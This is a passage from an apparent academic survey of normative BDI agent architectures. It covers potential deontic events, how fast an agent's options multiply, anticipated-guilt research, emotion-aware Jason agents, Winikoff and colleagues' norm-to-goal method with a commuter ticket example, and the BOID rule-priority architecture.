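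In both versions, Al would do the same tasks even if it ignored the potential deontic events and told the other party afterwards. The events make a difference when Al cannot tell the other party. If Chris is not under stress but Al has no way of contacting Chris, options 1, 5 and 7 disappear, leaving options 2 and 3 as the best. In option 2, Al neither does Chris's task nor warns Chris. In option 3, Al tells Bob that it won't do his task. If the norm about telling people cannot be ranked against the obligation to Bob, a socially responsible Al could do Chris's task. An agent with only the original three options would do Bob's task and discover the problem afterwards.

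### How fast the options multiply

Dignum and colleagues do not calculate how the number of options grows. The following counts are not from their paper but apply their rule for generating options to n obligations, of which the agent can meet at most one. Without the duties to tell, it has n + 1 options, because it can meet any one obligation or none. With them, there are two cases:

- If it meets none, it can tell or not tell each of n parties, which gives 2ⁿ options.
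- If it meets one, it can tell or not tell each of the other n − 1 parties. There are n obligations it could meet, which gives n · 2ⁿ⁻¹ options.

The total is 2ⁿ + n · 2ⁿ⁻¹.

| Obligations | Options without duties to tell | Options with duties to tell |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 20 |
| 5 | 6 | 112 |
| 10 | 11 | 6,144 |
| 20 | 21 | 11,534,336 |

The closure adds only n potential events. The growth comes from combining the responses in step 3. The number of options grows even faster if the obligations are compatible, because the agent can then do each task, skip it with a warning or skip it silently, which gives 3ⁿ options, or 59,049 for ten obligations.

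If at most one obligation can be met, and telling people is always possible and has no drawbacks, the only options worth considering are to meet one obligation and tell everyone else. For ten obligations, that is 10 options out of 6,144, and a program could generate just those. But this shortcut fails when telling people causes difficulties, which is when the potential events are most useful. If Al has time for only one phone call, for example, it has to consider whom to leave uninformed.

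### Whether the closure ends

Step 2 repeats until it produces no new events. In the example it stops after one round, because the introspective norm does not apply to the duty to tell, which it has just produced. That duty is a norm of the organisation, and the introspective norm's condition refers only to obligations that Al owes to a particular agent.

A small change would remove this safeguard. Suppose Al were obliged to tell Bob whenever it did not intend to do something for Bob. If Al did not intend to tell Bob that it was skipping a task, it would have to tell Bob that it was not going to tell. If it did not intend to do that either, the same obligation would arise again. Each round would add a new potential event, so the closure would never end. It would end if the program recorded only that Bob had been told, and not what Bob had been told, because the second round would then produce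 an event already in the set.

In general, the closure must end if the norms can produce only a finite number of different events, because every round except the last adds at least one new event. Dignum and colleagues do not state this condition or prove that their closure ends. Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap (2026), in *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus*, make the related assumption that only finitely many of an agent's actions create obligations, and that each of these actions makes a particular condition obligatory. In their example, an agent that unlocks a door acquires an obligation to get it locked again. Their method reduces questions about a later situation to questions about the initial one, so an agent could work out before unlocking the door what duty it would acquire.

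Broersen and colleagues accept that the full set of consequences may be infinite. In practice, BOID calculates as many as it can before the agent runs out of resources. This guarantees that the agent reaches a decision, but it may do so before BOID has calculated a duty that should have changed the decision.

### When the outcome is uncertain

Al can predict the duties in the table because they depend on its intentions, which it chooses, but a contrary-to-duty obligation depends on what actually happens. If Al intends to do Bob's task but has a one in five chance of failing, a duty to apologise could arise even if Al chooses the option meant to avoid it. The potential event would need a probability, which the modified interpreter does not provide.

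*Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes a duty of this kind in an agent that learns from rewards and whose moves can slip. The agent has a duty to reach a checkpoint with a probability of at least 0.7. If it slips north towards a playground, it acquires a duty to return to the start with a probability of at least 0.6, so that it can try again. The researchers forced the agent north and verified that the second duty held from there. More generally, they check which obligations hold in each state that would follow a violation. This method identifies duties that arise from bad luck as well as from decisions, but it does not determine how much weight the agent should give a duty that may never arise.

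An uncertain agent may also need options that change as it learns more. Al could start Bob's task and send a warning at noon if it is behind schedule. A set of plans to intend now does not specify when to switch between them, so a programmer would have to write the noon check into one of them. Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg, in *From Desires, Obligations and Norms to Goals*, mention a similar duty for team members to tell the others promptly when they recognise that a joint goal is no longer feasible. This duty arises from a belief rather than a decision, so an ordinary deontic event can trigger it.

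Pigozzi and van der Torre list procrastination and actions with undetermined outcomes among the challenges that deontic logic has to address. Procrastination is a problem here because, if the duty to tell Bob begins only when Al decides against the task, Al can avoid the duty by never deciding. It can put the task off until the deadline has passed without ever being obliged to warn Bob. A designer could close this loophole by requiring Al to warn Bob if it has not adopted the intention to do the task by a certain time.

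### What remains untested

Dignum and colleagues report no implementation or experiment. Their evidence is the example of Al, in which there are two obligations, the closure takes one round, and Al selects both events at the start. The last condition matters because PRS and dMARS take only one event per cycle. If Al had selected only the event for Bob's task, step 2 could not have added the duty to tell Chris. Al would have committed to Bob's task and discovered in the next cycle that it could not contact Chris. The modified interpreter therefore prevents late discoveries only among events that the agent selects together. Selecting more events prevents more late discoveries but also multiplies the options, and nobody has measured this trade-off.

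Dignum and colleagues did not develop the mechanism in their later paper. They call the logic from 2000 "very complicated" there and do not mention potential deontic events. Instead, they suggest that the agent compare the states its choices would lead to, including all the consequences. This could cover the duty to tell Bob, but only if the agent could work out that the duty was a consequence of its choice.

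Other designs handle such duties after the fact. Yan and colleagues describe agents that form a belief about a violation as soon as they become aware of it, and this belief may trigger another norm or plan. Such an agent can apologise to Bob, but it does not consider the apology it would owe when deciding whether to do the task.

*Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, 2026) compares five kinds of planning agent in a small search-and-rescue simulation. Moral obligations arise while the agents carry out an assigned task, and may conflict with it. One kind of agent ignores these obligations, and the other four can deviate from the task in different ways. The agents differ in how they trade off rescues, task completion and compliance with norms. The experiments provide evidence about how agents respond to obligations that arise during a task, but do not test whether agents foresee a duty that their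 own refusal would create. A direct test of the proposal by Dignum and colleagues could give two agents the same conflicting tasks, sometimes with no way to report a refusal, and let only one of them use potential deontic events.

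## How people foresee the consequences of breaking a norm, and what agent programs can match

Al's duty to warn Bob is only one possible consequence of breaking a norm. Someone who boards a train without a ticket risks a fine, and an inspector may tell them off in front of the other passengers. A colleague across the aisle may trust them less. If they are caught, they also acquire new duties, such as giving their name and paying by a certain date. They may feel guilty even if nobody notices.

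People can think about all these consequences before they board. A program can do so only if its designer has represented each one. The fine and the new duties depend on an inspection, and the loss of reputation depends on a witness. Guilt depends on neither, so an agent that considers only the fine treats an undetected violation as having no consequences.

Rebellon and Piquero, in *Anticipated Shaming and Criminal Offending*, cite criminological research suggesting that informal sanctions such as shaming may influence crime more than formal ones such as fines.

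### Do people who expect guilt comply more?

*The Relation of Moral Emotion Attributions to Prosocial and Antisocial Behavior* (Malti and Krettenauer, 2013) combines 42 studies of 8,009 children and adolescents aged 4 to 20. In a typical study, researchers describe a transgression, such as stealing or pushing another child off a swing. They ask how the culprit would feel, or how the participant would feel in the culprit's place, and compare the answers with a measure of the participant's own behaviour, usually a rating by an adult.

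Participants who expected more guilt or similar feelings behaved less antisocially, with an effect size of d = 0.39. This corresponds to a correlation of 0.19, so expected emotions account for less than 4% of the variation in antisocial behaviour. The relationship was stronger when researchers asked participants about their own feelings (d = 0.47) than when they asked about a story character's (d = 0.26).

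Expecting guilt is different from being prone to it. *Feeling guilty to remain innocent* reports a survey of 325 university students in which both were related to breaking rules, but only expected guilt was a significant predictor when the two were analyzed together.

More evidence is available on regret. *Anticipated Regret and Health Behavior* (Brewer, DeFrank and Gilkey, 2016) combined 81 studies with 45,618 participants. Expected regret correlated at 0.50 with people's intentions and 0.29 with their behaviour. Most of these studies concern decisions such as vaccination and cancer screening, where people may simply fear for their health, so they are only indirect evidence about norms. The studies of speeding and unsafe driving come closest to a legal norm, and in those the correlation with behaviour was 0.45.

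These correlations do not prove that foresight causes compliance. People who often break rules may expect little guilt because they have felt little in the past. About 95% of the 42 studies that Malti and Krettenauer combined were correlational. The experiments showed a larger effect (d = 0.91), but there were only about two of them.

Trials that try to change what people expect have found smaller effects. *Anticipated regret to increase uptake of colorectal cancer screening in Scotland (ARTICS)*, a trial protocol, describes an earlier experiment in which researchers invited three groups of women for cervical screening. The first group received no questionnaire, the second a questionnaire about screening, and the third the same questionnaire plus two questions about regret. Attendance was 21%, 26% and 26%, so the regret questions added nothing overall. Among women who returned the questionnaire,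 attendance was 44% without the regret questions and 65% with them, but these women had selected themselves. *Interventions to Engage Affective Forecasting in Health-Related Decision Making* (Ellis, Elwyn and colleagues, 2018) found small but consistent changes in behaviour across 38 studies of interventions that changed how people expected a choice to make them feel.

Researchers have also studied guilt that people already feel. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Effect of Guilt on Compliance* (2016) reports that making people feel guilty increases their compliance, with an average effect of ρ = 0.26 across 47 effect sizes. An agent could imitate this by complying more after a violation, but that would not help it foresee the consequences of its first violation.

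### Where human foresight fails

Children of four or five know that it is wrong to take another child's toy, but they often expect the thief to feel happy. Psychologists call this the happy-victimizer pattern. According to Malti and Krettenauer, children typically do not expect guilt or similar feelings until they are seven or eight. The younger children believe the norm but don't foresee one consequence of breaking it. An agent that stores norms but doesn't predict what follows from its plans has a similar limitation.

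Adults' foresight also has limits. Brewer and colleagues found that expecting to regret an action was less strongly related to people's intentions when the harm was more than a year away (−0.37, compared with −0.53 for nearer harm). The relationship was also weaker when the possible harm was illness rather than death (−0.36, compared with −0.55). The results for actual behaviour followed the same pattern but were not quite statistically significant, and the pattern did not appear for regret about failing to act.

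They also discuss omission bias, the tendency to judge a harmful action as worse than an equally harmful failure to act. An agent with this bias would break obligations more readily than prohibitions. However, expected regret correlated with behaviour almost as strongly for actions (−0.28) as for failures to act (0.29), so the bias does not seem to affect the strength of that relationship.

Whether a designer should copy these weaknesses depends on the agent's purpose. Agents that neglect distant penalties may be realistic in a simulation of commuters, but a house robot that did the same would just be less reliable.

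### Anticipated emotions in Jason agents

Jason is a widely used platform for programming BDI agents. *Introducing norms in the reasoning cycle of emotional aware Jason agents* (Pérez, Argente and colleagues, 2022) adds norms to an earlier version of Jason whose agents have moods. A mood is a pair of numbers between −1 and 1, one for pleasure and one for arousal.

When an agent receives a norm in a message, it stores the norm as a belief and creates two plans, one for complying and one for breaking the norm. The message includes an estimate of the emotion that compliance will produce. The plan for breaking the norm has the opposite emotional effect. The agent gives each plan a score and carries out the one with the higher score:

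- comply = (1 − rebelliousness) × % affected × (mood − new mood) + relevance
- break = rebelliousness × (100 − % affected) × (mood + new mood) − relevance

Rebelliousness is a fixed personality trait between 0 and 1. The percentage affected is the share of agents whose feelings depend on whether the norm is kept. Relevance is how important the norm is to the agent, and it rises when other agents react to the agent's behaviour and falls over time if none do. In the written explanation, a good mood makes compliance less likely, so a euphoric driver is less likely to stop at a red light.

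The demonstration is set at a university after the COVID-19 pandemic, where management requires professors to wear masks in classrooms. One professor is a conformist and the other is a rebel who at first ignores the rule. Students react with approval or disapproval, which raises the norm's relevance until the rebel complies too.

The published formulas do not produce this story, because under them the rebellious professor should wear a mask from the first day. The norm has a relevance of 50 and affects 100% of people, so breaking it scores −50 however rebellious the professor is. The expected change in mood is 0.5 in either direction. It is unclear whether "new mood" in the first formula means the mood after complying or after breaking the norm. The score for complying is between 0 and 50 on the first reading and between 50 and 100 on the second, so complying scores higher than breaking the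 norm either way.

Under the first reading, an agent's score for complying also falls as it expects to feel better after complying, which is odd. The second reading fits the written explanation better, because an agent that expects to feel bad after a violation is more inclined to comply.

Pérez and colleagues describe the scenario and illustrate it with diagrams. They report no measurements, no comparison with agents that lack emotions, and no data from people, so their claim that agents with emotions reproduce human societies more faithfully remains untested.

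The agents also anticipate emotions only in a limited sense. Management sends the conformist and the rebel professor the same estimate, 0.5 for both pleasure and arousal, and neither calculates its own. In the studies of children and adolescents, differences between people's expectations helped to predict their behaviour. Because the two professors receive the same estimate, differences between them have to come from their rebelliousness and current mood.

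### Turning a norm into a goal

In their 2026 method, Winikoff and colleagues let an agent consider the consequences of a violation without changing the platform on which it runs. They write each norm in a five-part format from Crawford and Ostrom:

| Part | Meaning | The ticket norm |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | Who has to follow the norm | A passenger on public transport |
| Deontic | Must, must not or may | Must |
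| Aim | The action or condition concerned | Have a valid ticket |
| Condition | When the norm applies | When riding public transport |
| Or else | What follows from a violation | Pay a fine |

A programmer then turns the norm into a goal with three plans. The agent can violate the norm by doing nothing, conform by buying a ticket, or do nothing because the norm does not apply to it, as it is not a paying passenger. The result is a goal-plan tree, in which each goal branches into the plans that could achieve it and each plan branches into its actions and subgoals.

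The programmer puts a prohibited action inside the norm's own tree. If passengers must not make phone calls, the programmer replaces every phone call in the agent's plans with a link to the goal for that norm. The plan for violating the norm includes the call, and the plan for conforming leaves it out. The agent therefore decides whether to conform each time it would otherwise have made a call.

The programmer also has to link the agent's ordinary plans to the ticket norm. The agent's goal is to get to work, and one of its plans is to go to the station, board the train, wait and get off. If passengers can buy tickets only at the station, the link has to come while the agent is there, but it can come earlier if they can buy them online. The norm does not specify where the link belongs, so the programmer has to know how the railway sells tickets.

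The method leaves out permissions because they do not restrict what an agent does, so a programmer has to write any exemption into the definition of who must comply. For example, Winikoff and colleagues exempt children under five by changing the definition of a paying passenger. In Tufiş and Ganascia's six-part format, a programmer could instead write the same exception as a separate norm, in the form of a permission.

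The "or else" part is often a norm itself. For example, a passenger without a ticket must pay a fine. But the method represents the fine only as a disadvantage of the plan to violate the norm, so the agent foresees the expense without considering how it would pay or what would happen if it could not. A programmer could presumably represent the duty to pay as a separate tree and link it to the plan for travelling without a ticket. The agent would then have plans for meeting that duty, as it would with a potential deontic event.

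### Valuings and the choice of transport

The agent has four ways to get to work. The programmer labels each one with valuings, which are short descriptions of the features that matter to the choice:

| Option | Valuings |
|---|---|
| Walk, if it is close enough | Slow, sustainable, no cost |
| Use a ride-sharing service | Fast, high cost |
| Drive, if the agent has a car | Fast, medium cost |
| Use public transport | Medium speed, sustainable |
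| Violate the ticket norm | Cost of the fine, loss of reputation |
| Comply with the ticket norm | Cost of the ticket, which supports a public good |

The values an agent assigns to breaking or following the ticket rule also affect how it values public transport, because an agent that takes the train has to do one or the other.

The programmer defines which combinations of valuings the agent prefers over others, so the agent does not have to add the valuings up. An option counts as best if the agent prefers no other option to it. In the example, the agent compares speed first and uses cost only to break ties. An agent that values sustainability treats sustainable options as one step faster, so the train ties with the car on speed.

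The program uses numbers for costs: 3 for ride-sharing, 2 for driving, 1 for a ticket and 1.5 for the anticipated fine. The last figure already allows for the chance of not being caught. The agent also multiplies the price of the ticket by a factor that represents how it feels about paying for a public good. For an agent that values sustainability, the results are as follows:

- With a factor of 0.5, the ticket feels like 0.5. This is less than 1.5, so the agent takes the train and buys a ticket.
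- With a factor of 2, the ticket feels like 2. The agent takes the train and knowingly travels without a ticket.
- With a factor of 1 and a lower cost for driving, the agent drives. Without the norm it would have taken the train, because it would not have counted the cost of a ticket or a fine.

An agent that does not value sustainability drives if it has a car and otherwise uses ride-sharing, since both are faster than the train.

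At a factor of 1.5, the ticket and the fine both feel like 1.5 to the agent, so it prefers neither plan and both count as best. According to Pérez and colleagues, Jason by default selects plans in the order they appear in the code. The published code lists the plan that violates the norm first, so in a tie the agent would travel without a ticket. A programmer who wanted it to comply instead could swap the two plans.

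### When reputation changes the decision

Suppose, with invented prices, that a ticket costs 3, the fine is 60, and an inspector checks 1 trip in 25. The average cost of travelling without a ticket is

60 × 1/25 = 2.40

This is 0.60 less than the ticket, so an agent that considers only money will not buy one. Now suppose that being caught would also damage the agent's reputation, and that the agent would pay 20 to avoid this. The average cost becomes

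(60 + 20) × 1/25 = 3.20

and buying the ticket is now better. Any loss of reputation worth more than 15 is enough to reverse the decision. If the agent instead feels guilty on every trip without a ticket, guilt worth more than 0.60 is enough, because it does not depend on an inspection.

Winikoff and colleagues say only that the agent combines the fine "in some way" with the chance of paying it. They point out that people tend not to multiply outcomes by probabilities, and they also want designers to be able to compare options without converting everything into one number.

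The example includes loss of reputation among its valuings, but this has no effect on the agent's choice because the published preference rules compare only speed, sustainability and cost. A designer who wanted reputation to count would have to decide where to rank it. If the agent compares reputation before cost, it will never travel without a ticket to save money, however much it could save. If it compares reputation after cost, reputation matters only when the agent rates the ticket and the fine as equally expensive. To express that a loss of reputation is worth 20, the designer needs a rule that trades reputation against cost. The method permits such rules, including weighted sums, but the designer then has to supply the numbers that valuings were meant to avoid.

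### How the method compares with earlier designs

Winikoff and colleagues compare their method with earlier work on four features: whether an agent can add steps to a plan because of a norm, violate a norm intentionally, take norms into account when it selects a plan, and run on an unmodified BDI platform. This is their own assessment:

| Approach | Adds steps | Can violate | Selects plan | Unmodified platform |
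|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normative AgentSpeak(L) | No | No | Qualified | No |
| N-2APL | No | Yes | No | No |
| N-Jason | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| NBDI | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| ν-BDI | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| JaCaMo | No | Yes | No | No |
| Social commitments | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Winikoff and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

JaCaMo, which combines Jason with a model of organisations, informs an agent of a new obligation but provides no way to reason about that obligation. Social commitments are promises between agents, usually without a stated penalty.

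Some of these judgements are disputable. Normative AgentSpeak(L) adds a whole plan when an agent accepts an obligation, so the "no" in the first column makes sense only if adding steps means extending a plan the agent already has. N-Jason gets a "yes" for violation, but Pérez and colleagues say its agents cannot judge whether breaking a norm would benefit them, because the agents consider only priorities and deadlines.

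The comparison also leaves out the emotion-aware agents from 2022. When a professor in the mask scenario decides to comply, its new plan adds putting on a mask to the usual steps for entering a classroom. The professor can also choose to break the norm. But these agents need a modified version of Jason, so the 2026 method still has the advantage of running on standard software.

Winikoff and colleagues extend the example with concession tickets to show that a programmer can add norms easily. Passengers entitled to a concession must buy a ticket and carry a card that proves their entitlement. The new tree has four plans instead of three because passengers can break the norm in two ways, by travelling without a ticket or by travelling on a concession ticket without the card. The programmer has to add the tree, adjust the link to the norms and exclude concession holders from the original ticket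 norm. The rest of the program stays the same.

They also show how an agent can reconsider whether to follow a norm after its plan fails. In this version, the agent may work from home, but only three days a week. It therefore sets out for the office, but fails to get there and is running late for a meeting. Being on time matters more to it than keeping to the limit, so it breaks the limit and joins from home.

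The code for the examples is complete and runs, but all the scenarios are small variations on one commuter's journey. Winikoff and colleagues leave a larger system and measurements of the extra running time to future work.

### Prohibitions on states

The method has difficulty with rules that forbid a state, such as "you must not be on the train without a ticket". Following such a rule requires look-ahead, which Winikoff and colleagues acknowledge BDI platforms lack. A plan in Jason specifies when the agent may use it and what to do, but not what will be true afterwards. The agent also chooses how to achieve many of a plan's subgoals only when it reaches them, so it may not know at the start which actions it will perform.

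Under their substitute, a ban on boarding without a ticket, an agent can still enter the forbidden state without performing the forbidden action. For example, it might board with a valid ticket, fall asleep, and still be on the train after the last stop the ticket covers, which violates the original norm but not the substitute. The original norm would also give the agent a reason to get off or pay for the rest of the journey, whereas the substitute requires nothing more once the agent has boarded.

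Second, the substitute may forbid actions that would do no harm. If the house robot is forbidden to open the back door because the cat must stay indoors, it has to leave the door closed even when the cat is asleep in a locked bedroom. A designer can add exceptions and prohibit more actions, but only for cases they have foreseen, so the designer has to look ahead instead of the agent.

Winikoff and colleagues suggest extending existing methods for adding look-ahead planning to BDI agents, or passing summaries of actions' effects up through the goal-plan tree. Both approaches need information about those effects, which Winikoff and colleagues elsewhere describe as a significant extra burden for the programmer. ν-BDI already requires this information to simulate plans, so the limitation applies to standard platforms, not to BDI agents in general.

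The emotion-aware agents look ahead in a simpler way. The students in the mask scenario dislike seeing professors wear masks outdoors, although no rule forbids it. If a professor does so, each student response might count −0.1 for pleasure and −0.2 for arousal. Once both totals pass −0.5, which takes six such responses, the professor searches its plans for any that could leave it outdoors with a mask on. For any it finds, it creates a copy in which it takes the mask off first.

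This works because the plans explicitly add and remove beliefs such as "on campus" and "wearing a mask", so the agent can read the plans to predict the result. It could not predict this way that a ticket would expire during a delay, because no step in the plan makes the train late. The agent starts searching only after repeated disapproval, so it foresees the state for future trips but not for the first.

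### Norms learned while the agent is running

The method of Winikoff and colleagues can't yet handle norms that an agent learns while running. They list this as future work and say it requires adding plans at run time. Someone would also have to find the right place for the link. At present a programmer does this by studying the agent's plans, and automating it would again require information about the effects of actions.

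The agent can still respond to some changes. The program stores valuings as beliefs, so an agent that learned that fines had doubled could update the cost of a violation and start buying tickets. It can also stop applying the norm when it no longer believes it is a paying passenger. But the norm itself consists of plans and links, so if the railway banned eating on trains, the agent could not add the ban as a new belief and take it into account on the next journey.

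The professors in the mask scenario can do this because they build their plans when a norm arrives. However, management's message has to contain more than the norm. It names "enter classroom", the event that triggers the professors' existing plan, and includes the step of putting on a mask. Management therefore has to know what the professors' programs call this event. If a visiting professor's program used a different name, the visitor could receive the message, store the norm and still walk into the classroom without a mask.

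## Obligations as a separate attitude beside belief and desire

The BOID (beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires) architecture, which Broersen and colleagues presented in 2001, stores an agent's obligations in a component separate from its beliefs. In BOID, an obligation is a rule that produces goals directly, as a desire does, so it doesn't need the extra link that the visiting professor's belief about masks needs.

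Broersen and colleagues had in mind an agent with more duties and wishes than it can satisfy. Its main problem is deciding which to follow, so most of the design deals with conflicts between them.

### Four sets of rules

Each component is a set of conditional rules of the form a → w. The meaning of a rule depends on the component that contains it:

| Component | Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | rain → wet streets | If it rains, the streets are wet |
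| Obligations | non-smoking area → no smoking | In a non-smoking area, the agent ought not to smoke |
| Intentions | always → attend the conference | The agent has already decided to attend |
| Desires | always → long holiday | The agent would like a long holiday |

The type of rule determines how to read its conclusion, because the formulas contain no symbol for "ought" or "want". If "the debt is paid" is the conclusion of a belief rule, the agent expects payment, whereas an obligation rule with the same conclusion means that the agent ought to pay. The rules are also defeasible, so the agent can leave a rule unapplied when its conclusion conflicts with something already established.

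Conflicts can arise within any one of the four components (beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires) or between any two, three or all four, which makes fifteen types. A duty to be honest may clash with a duty to be polite. A duty to visit one's mother-in-law this weekend may clash with the belief that there is no time, or with a plan to attend a conference. Three components conflict when an agent intends to go to a conference, wants to travel cheaply and believes that travel to this conference is expensive.

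### How the agent builds a consistent set of goals

The agent resolves these conflicts by applying its rules in order of priority:

1. It starts with its observations, which no rule can override.
2. It looks for applicable rules. A rule a → w is applicable if a is already in the set and the negation of w is not.
3. It applies the applicable rule with the highest priority and adds the conclusion to the set, along with everything that follows from it logically.
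4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until no rule adds anything new.

The finished set is an extension. It is consistent as long as the observations are, because the agent never adds a conclusion that the set already contradicts.

Under the definition from 2001, a rule that the agent has already applied still counts as applicable, so the agent would choose the same top-ranked rule at every step and never reach the others. *A Classification of Cognitive Agents* (Dastani and van der Torre, 2002) adds the missing requirement that the rule's conclusion is not yet in the set. It also reverses the priority numbering, so that the rule with the highest number goes first instead of the one with the lowest.

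If two rules have the same priority, the agent follows each one separately and may end up with several extensions. Dastani and van der Torre describe an agent that believes it is in a non-smoking area. It intends to smoke, but also intends not to smoke in non-smoking areas. If the second intention has higher priority, the agent does not smoke in the only extension. If the two have equal priority, there is also a second extension, in which it smokes.

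### Realistic, social, selfish and stable agents

A designer can rank whole components instead of single rules. There are 24 ways to rank four components, and six of them put beliefs first. An agent with one of these six orders is realistic, because it never gives up a belief in order to keep a goal. The other types depend on the order of the remaining components. Each order below is written as a string of initials, so BIOD means beliefs, then intentions, then obligations, then desires. (BOID is therefore both the name of the architecture and one of its orders.)

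| Order | Social or selfish | Stable in 2001 | Stable in 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIOD | Social | Yes | Yes |
| BIDO | Selfish | Yes | Yes |
| BOID | Social | No | Yes |
| BODI | Social | No | No |
| BDIO | Selfish | No | No |
| BDOI | Selfish | No | No |

A social agent ranks obligations above desires, and a selfish agent does the reverse. Under a 2001 definition, an agent is stable if its intentions override both its desires and its obligations. Dastani and van der Torre require only that its intentions override its desires.

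A social agent can still break its obligations. For example, a BIOD agent that intends to go to the cinema and then learns that it is obliged to visit its mother still goes to the cinema, unless something prompts it to reconsider. A selfish agent still meets every obligation that does not conflict with its desires or, in some priority orders, its intentions.

### One conflict under two orders

Dastani and van der Torre describe two friends who are each obliged to settle a debt, intend to attend a conference and desire a holiday. Each believes that he can afford only one of the three. They tell this as a story, but it is easy to write as one obligation, one intention and one desire, all unconditional, and three belief rules under which each activity excludes the other two.

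| Step | Order BOID | Order BDIO |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | None | None |
| Belief rules | None applies yet | None applies yet |
| Next component | Obligation: pay the debt | Desire: go on holiday |
| Belief rules again | No conference, no holiday | No conference, debt not paid |
| Other components | Nothing more applies | Nothing more applies |
| Extension | Debt paid, no conference, no holiday | Holiday, no conference, debt not paid |

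The agents have the same rules and differ only in how they rank them. The second friend finds that every travel agency is sold out, and the observation "no holiday" blocks his desire at the start. The BDIO order then moves on to his intention, so he attends the conference, as in the story. The first friend once pays the debt and later, in the same situation, chooses the conference. No strict order produces both choices, but because he ranks obligations and intentions equally, he could have two extensions, one for each choice.

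Ranking by component does not account for the importance of individual obligations and desires, so a selfish agent would skip a large payment to take a short holiday. Dastani and van der Torre suggest dividing a component into smaller ones with different priorities, so that some obligations rank above a given desire and others below it.

### Feedback before commitment

In BOID's feedback loop, shown in the table, the agent returns to its belief rules after applying an obligation or a desire. A new belief may then trigger another obligation. In an example from Broersen and colleagues, the duty to go and help your neighbours leads to a duty to tell them you are coming.

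They do not write out the case of Al, who owes incompatible tasks to Bob and Chris, as rules, but it could look like this:

- Obligation: always → do Bob's task
- Obligation: always → do Chris's task
- Beliefs: doing either task rules out the other
- Obligation: Bob's task not done → tell Bob

If the obligations have equal priority, there are two extensions. In one, Al does Bob's task instead of Chris's. In the other, Al does Chris's task instead of Bob's and tells Bob. Al therefore discovers the duty to tell Bob before choosing between the tasks.

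Another component then selects one extension and passes it to the planner. If the planner can't find a feasible plan, it receives the next best extension. For example, if Al first selects the extension with Chris's task and the planner finds no way to contact Bob, Al falls back on Bob's task, which is the result Dignum and colleagues wanted.

But suppose Al knows from the start that it will not be able to tell Bob. The observations then include "Bob is not told", which blocks the rule about telling him. The extension with Chris's task no longer contains a duty to tell Bob, so the planner has no basis for rejecting it. Knowing more may therefore lead Al to make a worse decision. To prevent this, the program would have to record obligations whose conditions hold but whose conclusions are blocked.

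The choice of extension needs such a record too. Broersen and colleagues list six selection strategies, including a random choice and a preference for extensions with more beliefs or more desires. They acknowledge that all six have drawbacks and leave the choice among them to further research. If Al preferred the extension in which it meets more obligations, it would do Chris's task and tell Bob, which meets two obligations, rather than do Bob's task, which meets only one. The duty to tell Bob would then count in favour of this option, even though it arises only because Al fails to do Bob's task.

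Broersen and colleagues wrote a prototype in the programming language Prolog to try out the agent types on their examples. They report no measurements of how it performs with larger sets of rules.

### Why not put obligations among the beliefs?

The first argument for keeping the components separate is realism. In an example that Broersen and colleagues take from Richmond Thomason, an agent wants a long holiday but believes that it can't get time off work and can't have the holiday without it. If beliefs are applied first, the extension is {no time off, no holiday}. If the desire is applied first, the extension is {holiday, no time off}, which is wishful thinking. Broersen and colleagues apply the same reasoning to obligations. When a belief conflicts with an obligation, a violation has occurred, and the agent should keep believing that it occurred even though it ought not to have.

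Suppose a designer moves the obligation rules into the belief component, so that the house robot has the belief rule "owner asks for a beer → beer is delivered". When the owner asks, the robot concludes that the beer has been delivered. Because beliefs override everything else, no desire or intention can correct this conclusion, and the robot treats its duty as already done.

Broersen, Dastani and van der Torre (2005), in *Beliefs, Obligations, Intentions, and Desires as Components in an Agent Architecture*, give a reason of a different kind, which concerns the logic of each component. They use input/output logic, a family of logics in which a component's conclusions need not include the information it started from. The rule that does include it is called identity:

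from input a, conclude a

Identity, the principle that a component's inputs are also among its outputs, suits beliefs but not desires or obligations. An agent that sees rain should believe that it is raining, but if you want to go to the dentist and believe that it will hurt, you don't necessarily want the pain. A component that merges beliefs and obligations has to accept or reject identity for all its rules. If it accepts identity, an agent that observes an unpaid debt will conclude that the debt ought to be unpaid. If it rejects identity, the agent may see rain without believing that it is raining.

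The 2005 paper does not apply this distinction consistently. It says that BOID components in general pass on their input together with whatever they add, which amounts to identity for all four. Extensions also have no labels, so the program must record separately which of their formulas are goals and which are facts.

Broersen and colleagues also give an example that limits the argument from realism. An agent believes that a fence is white and desires it to be green. This is not wishful thinking, because the agent can paint the fence. The belief is about the present and the desire is about the future, so they don't conflict. Similarly, if the robot sees that its owner has no beer, this blocks the rule "owner asks → beer is delivered", and the duty disappears just when the robot should act on it. This failure comes from leaving out times and also happens if the rule is in the obligation component,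 so it doesn't count against merging.

When times are added, the rule becomes "owner asks → beer is delivered by nine", and the present lack of beer no longer blocks it. But in the merged design, the robot then believes that the beer will be delivered by nine, so it still has no reason to fetch one. The fence example therefore does not refute the argument against merging.

### The reply, and the rule it needs

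Someone who stores norms as beliefs can answer that the robot should believe "delivery is obligatory", not "the beer is delivered". In BOID's notation:

- Belief: owner asks → delivery is obligatory

If the robot observes the request and the missing beer, its extension is the consistent set {owner asks, beer not delivered, delivery is obligatory}. Identity causes no trouble either, because repeating a fact about what is obligatory does not make any other fact obligatory.

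The reply meets the objection, but the extension contains no goal. Nothing in it tells the planner to get the beer delivered. The robot needs another rule, for example among its desires:

- Desire: delivery is obligatory → beer is delivered by nine

Tufiş and Ganascia's agent does this with bridge rules. In BOID, the designer also has to decide how the new rule ranks against the robot's other desires. If all desires have the same priority, the robot can be neither social nor selfish, since it doesn't distinguish its duties from its wishes. To make it social, the designer has to give the rules that start from obligations a higher priority than the rest. Those rules then form a separate group, which is effectively an obligation component.

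So the argument shows that the rules that turn duties into goals should be separate from the beliefs, but not that the norms themselves should be. Keeping norms among the beliefs also allows an agent to believe that a norm exists without accepting it, which BOID cannot easily represent. In BOID a single rule both represents the obligation and moves the agent to fulfil it, so even the selfish friend pays his debt if nothing else competes for the money. A designer who wanted him to be indifferent to the debt would have to delete the rule, and the friend would then not know that he owed anything. An agent could avoid this by storing norms as beliefs and having obligation rules only for the norms it accepts.

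### The version in defeasible logic

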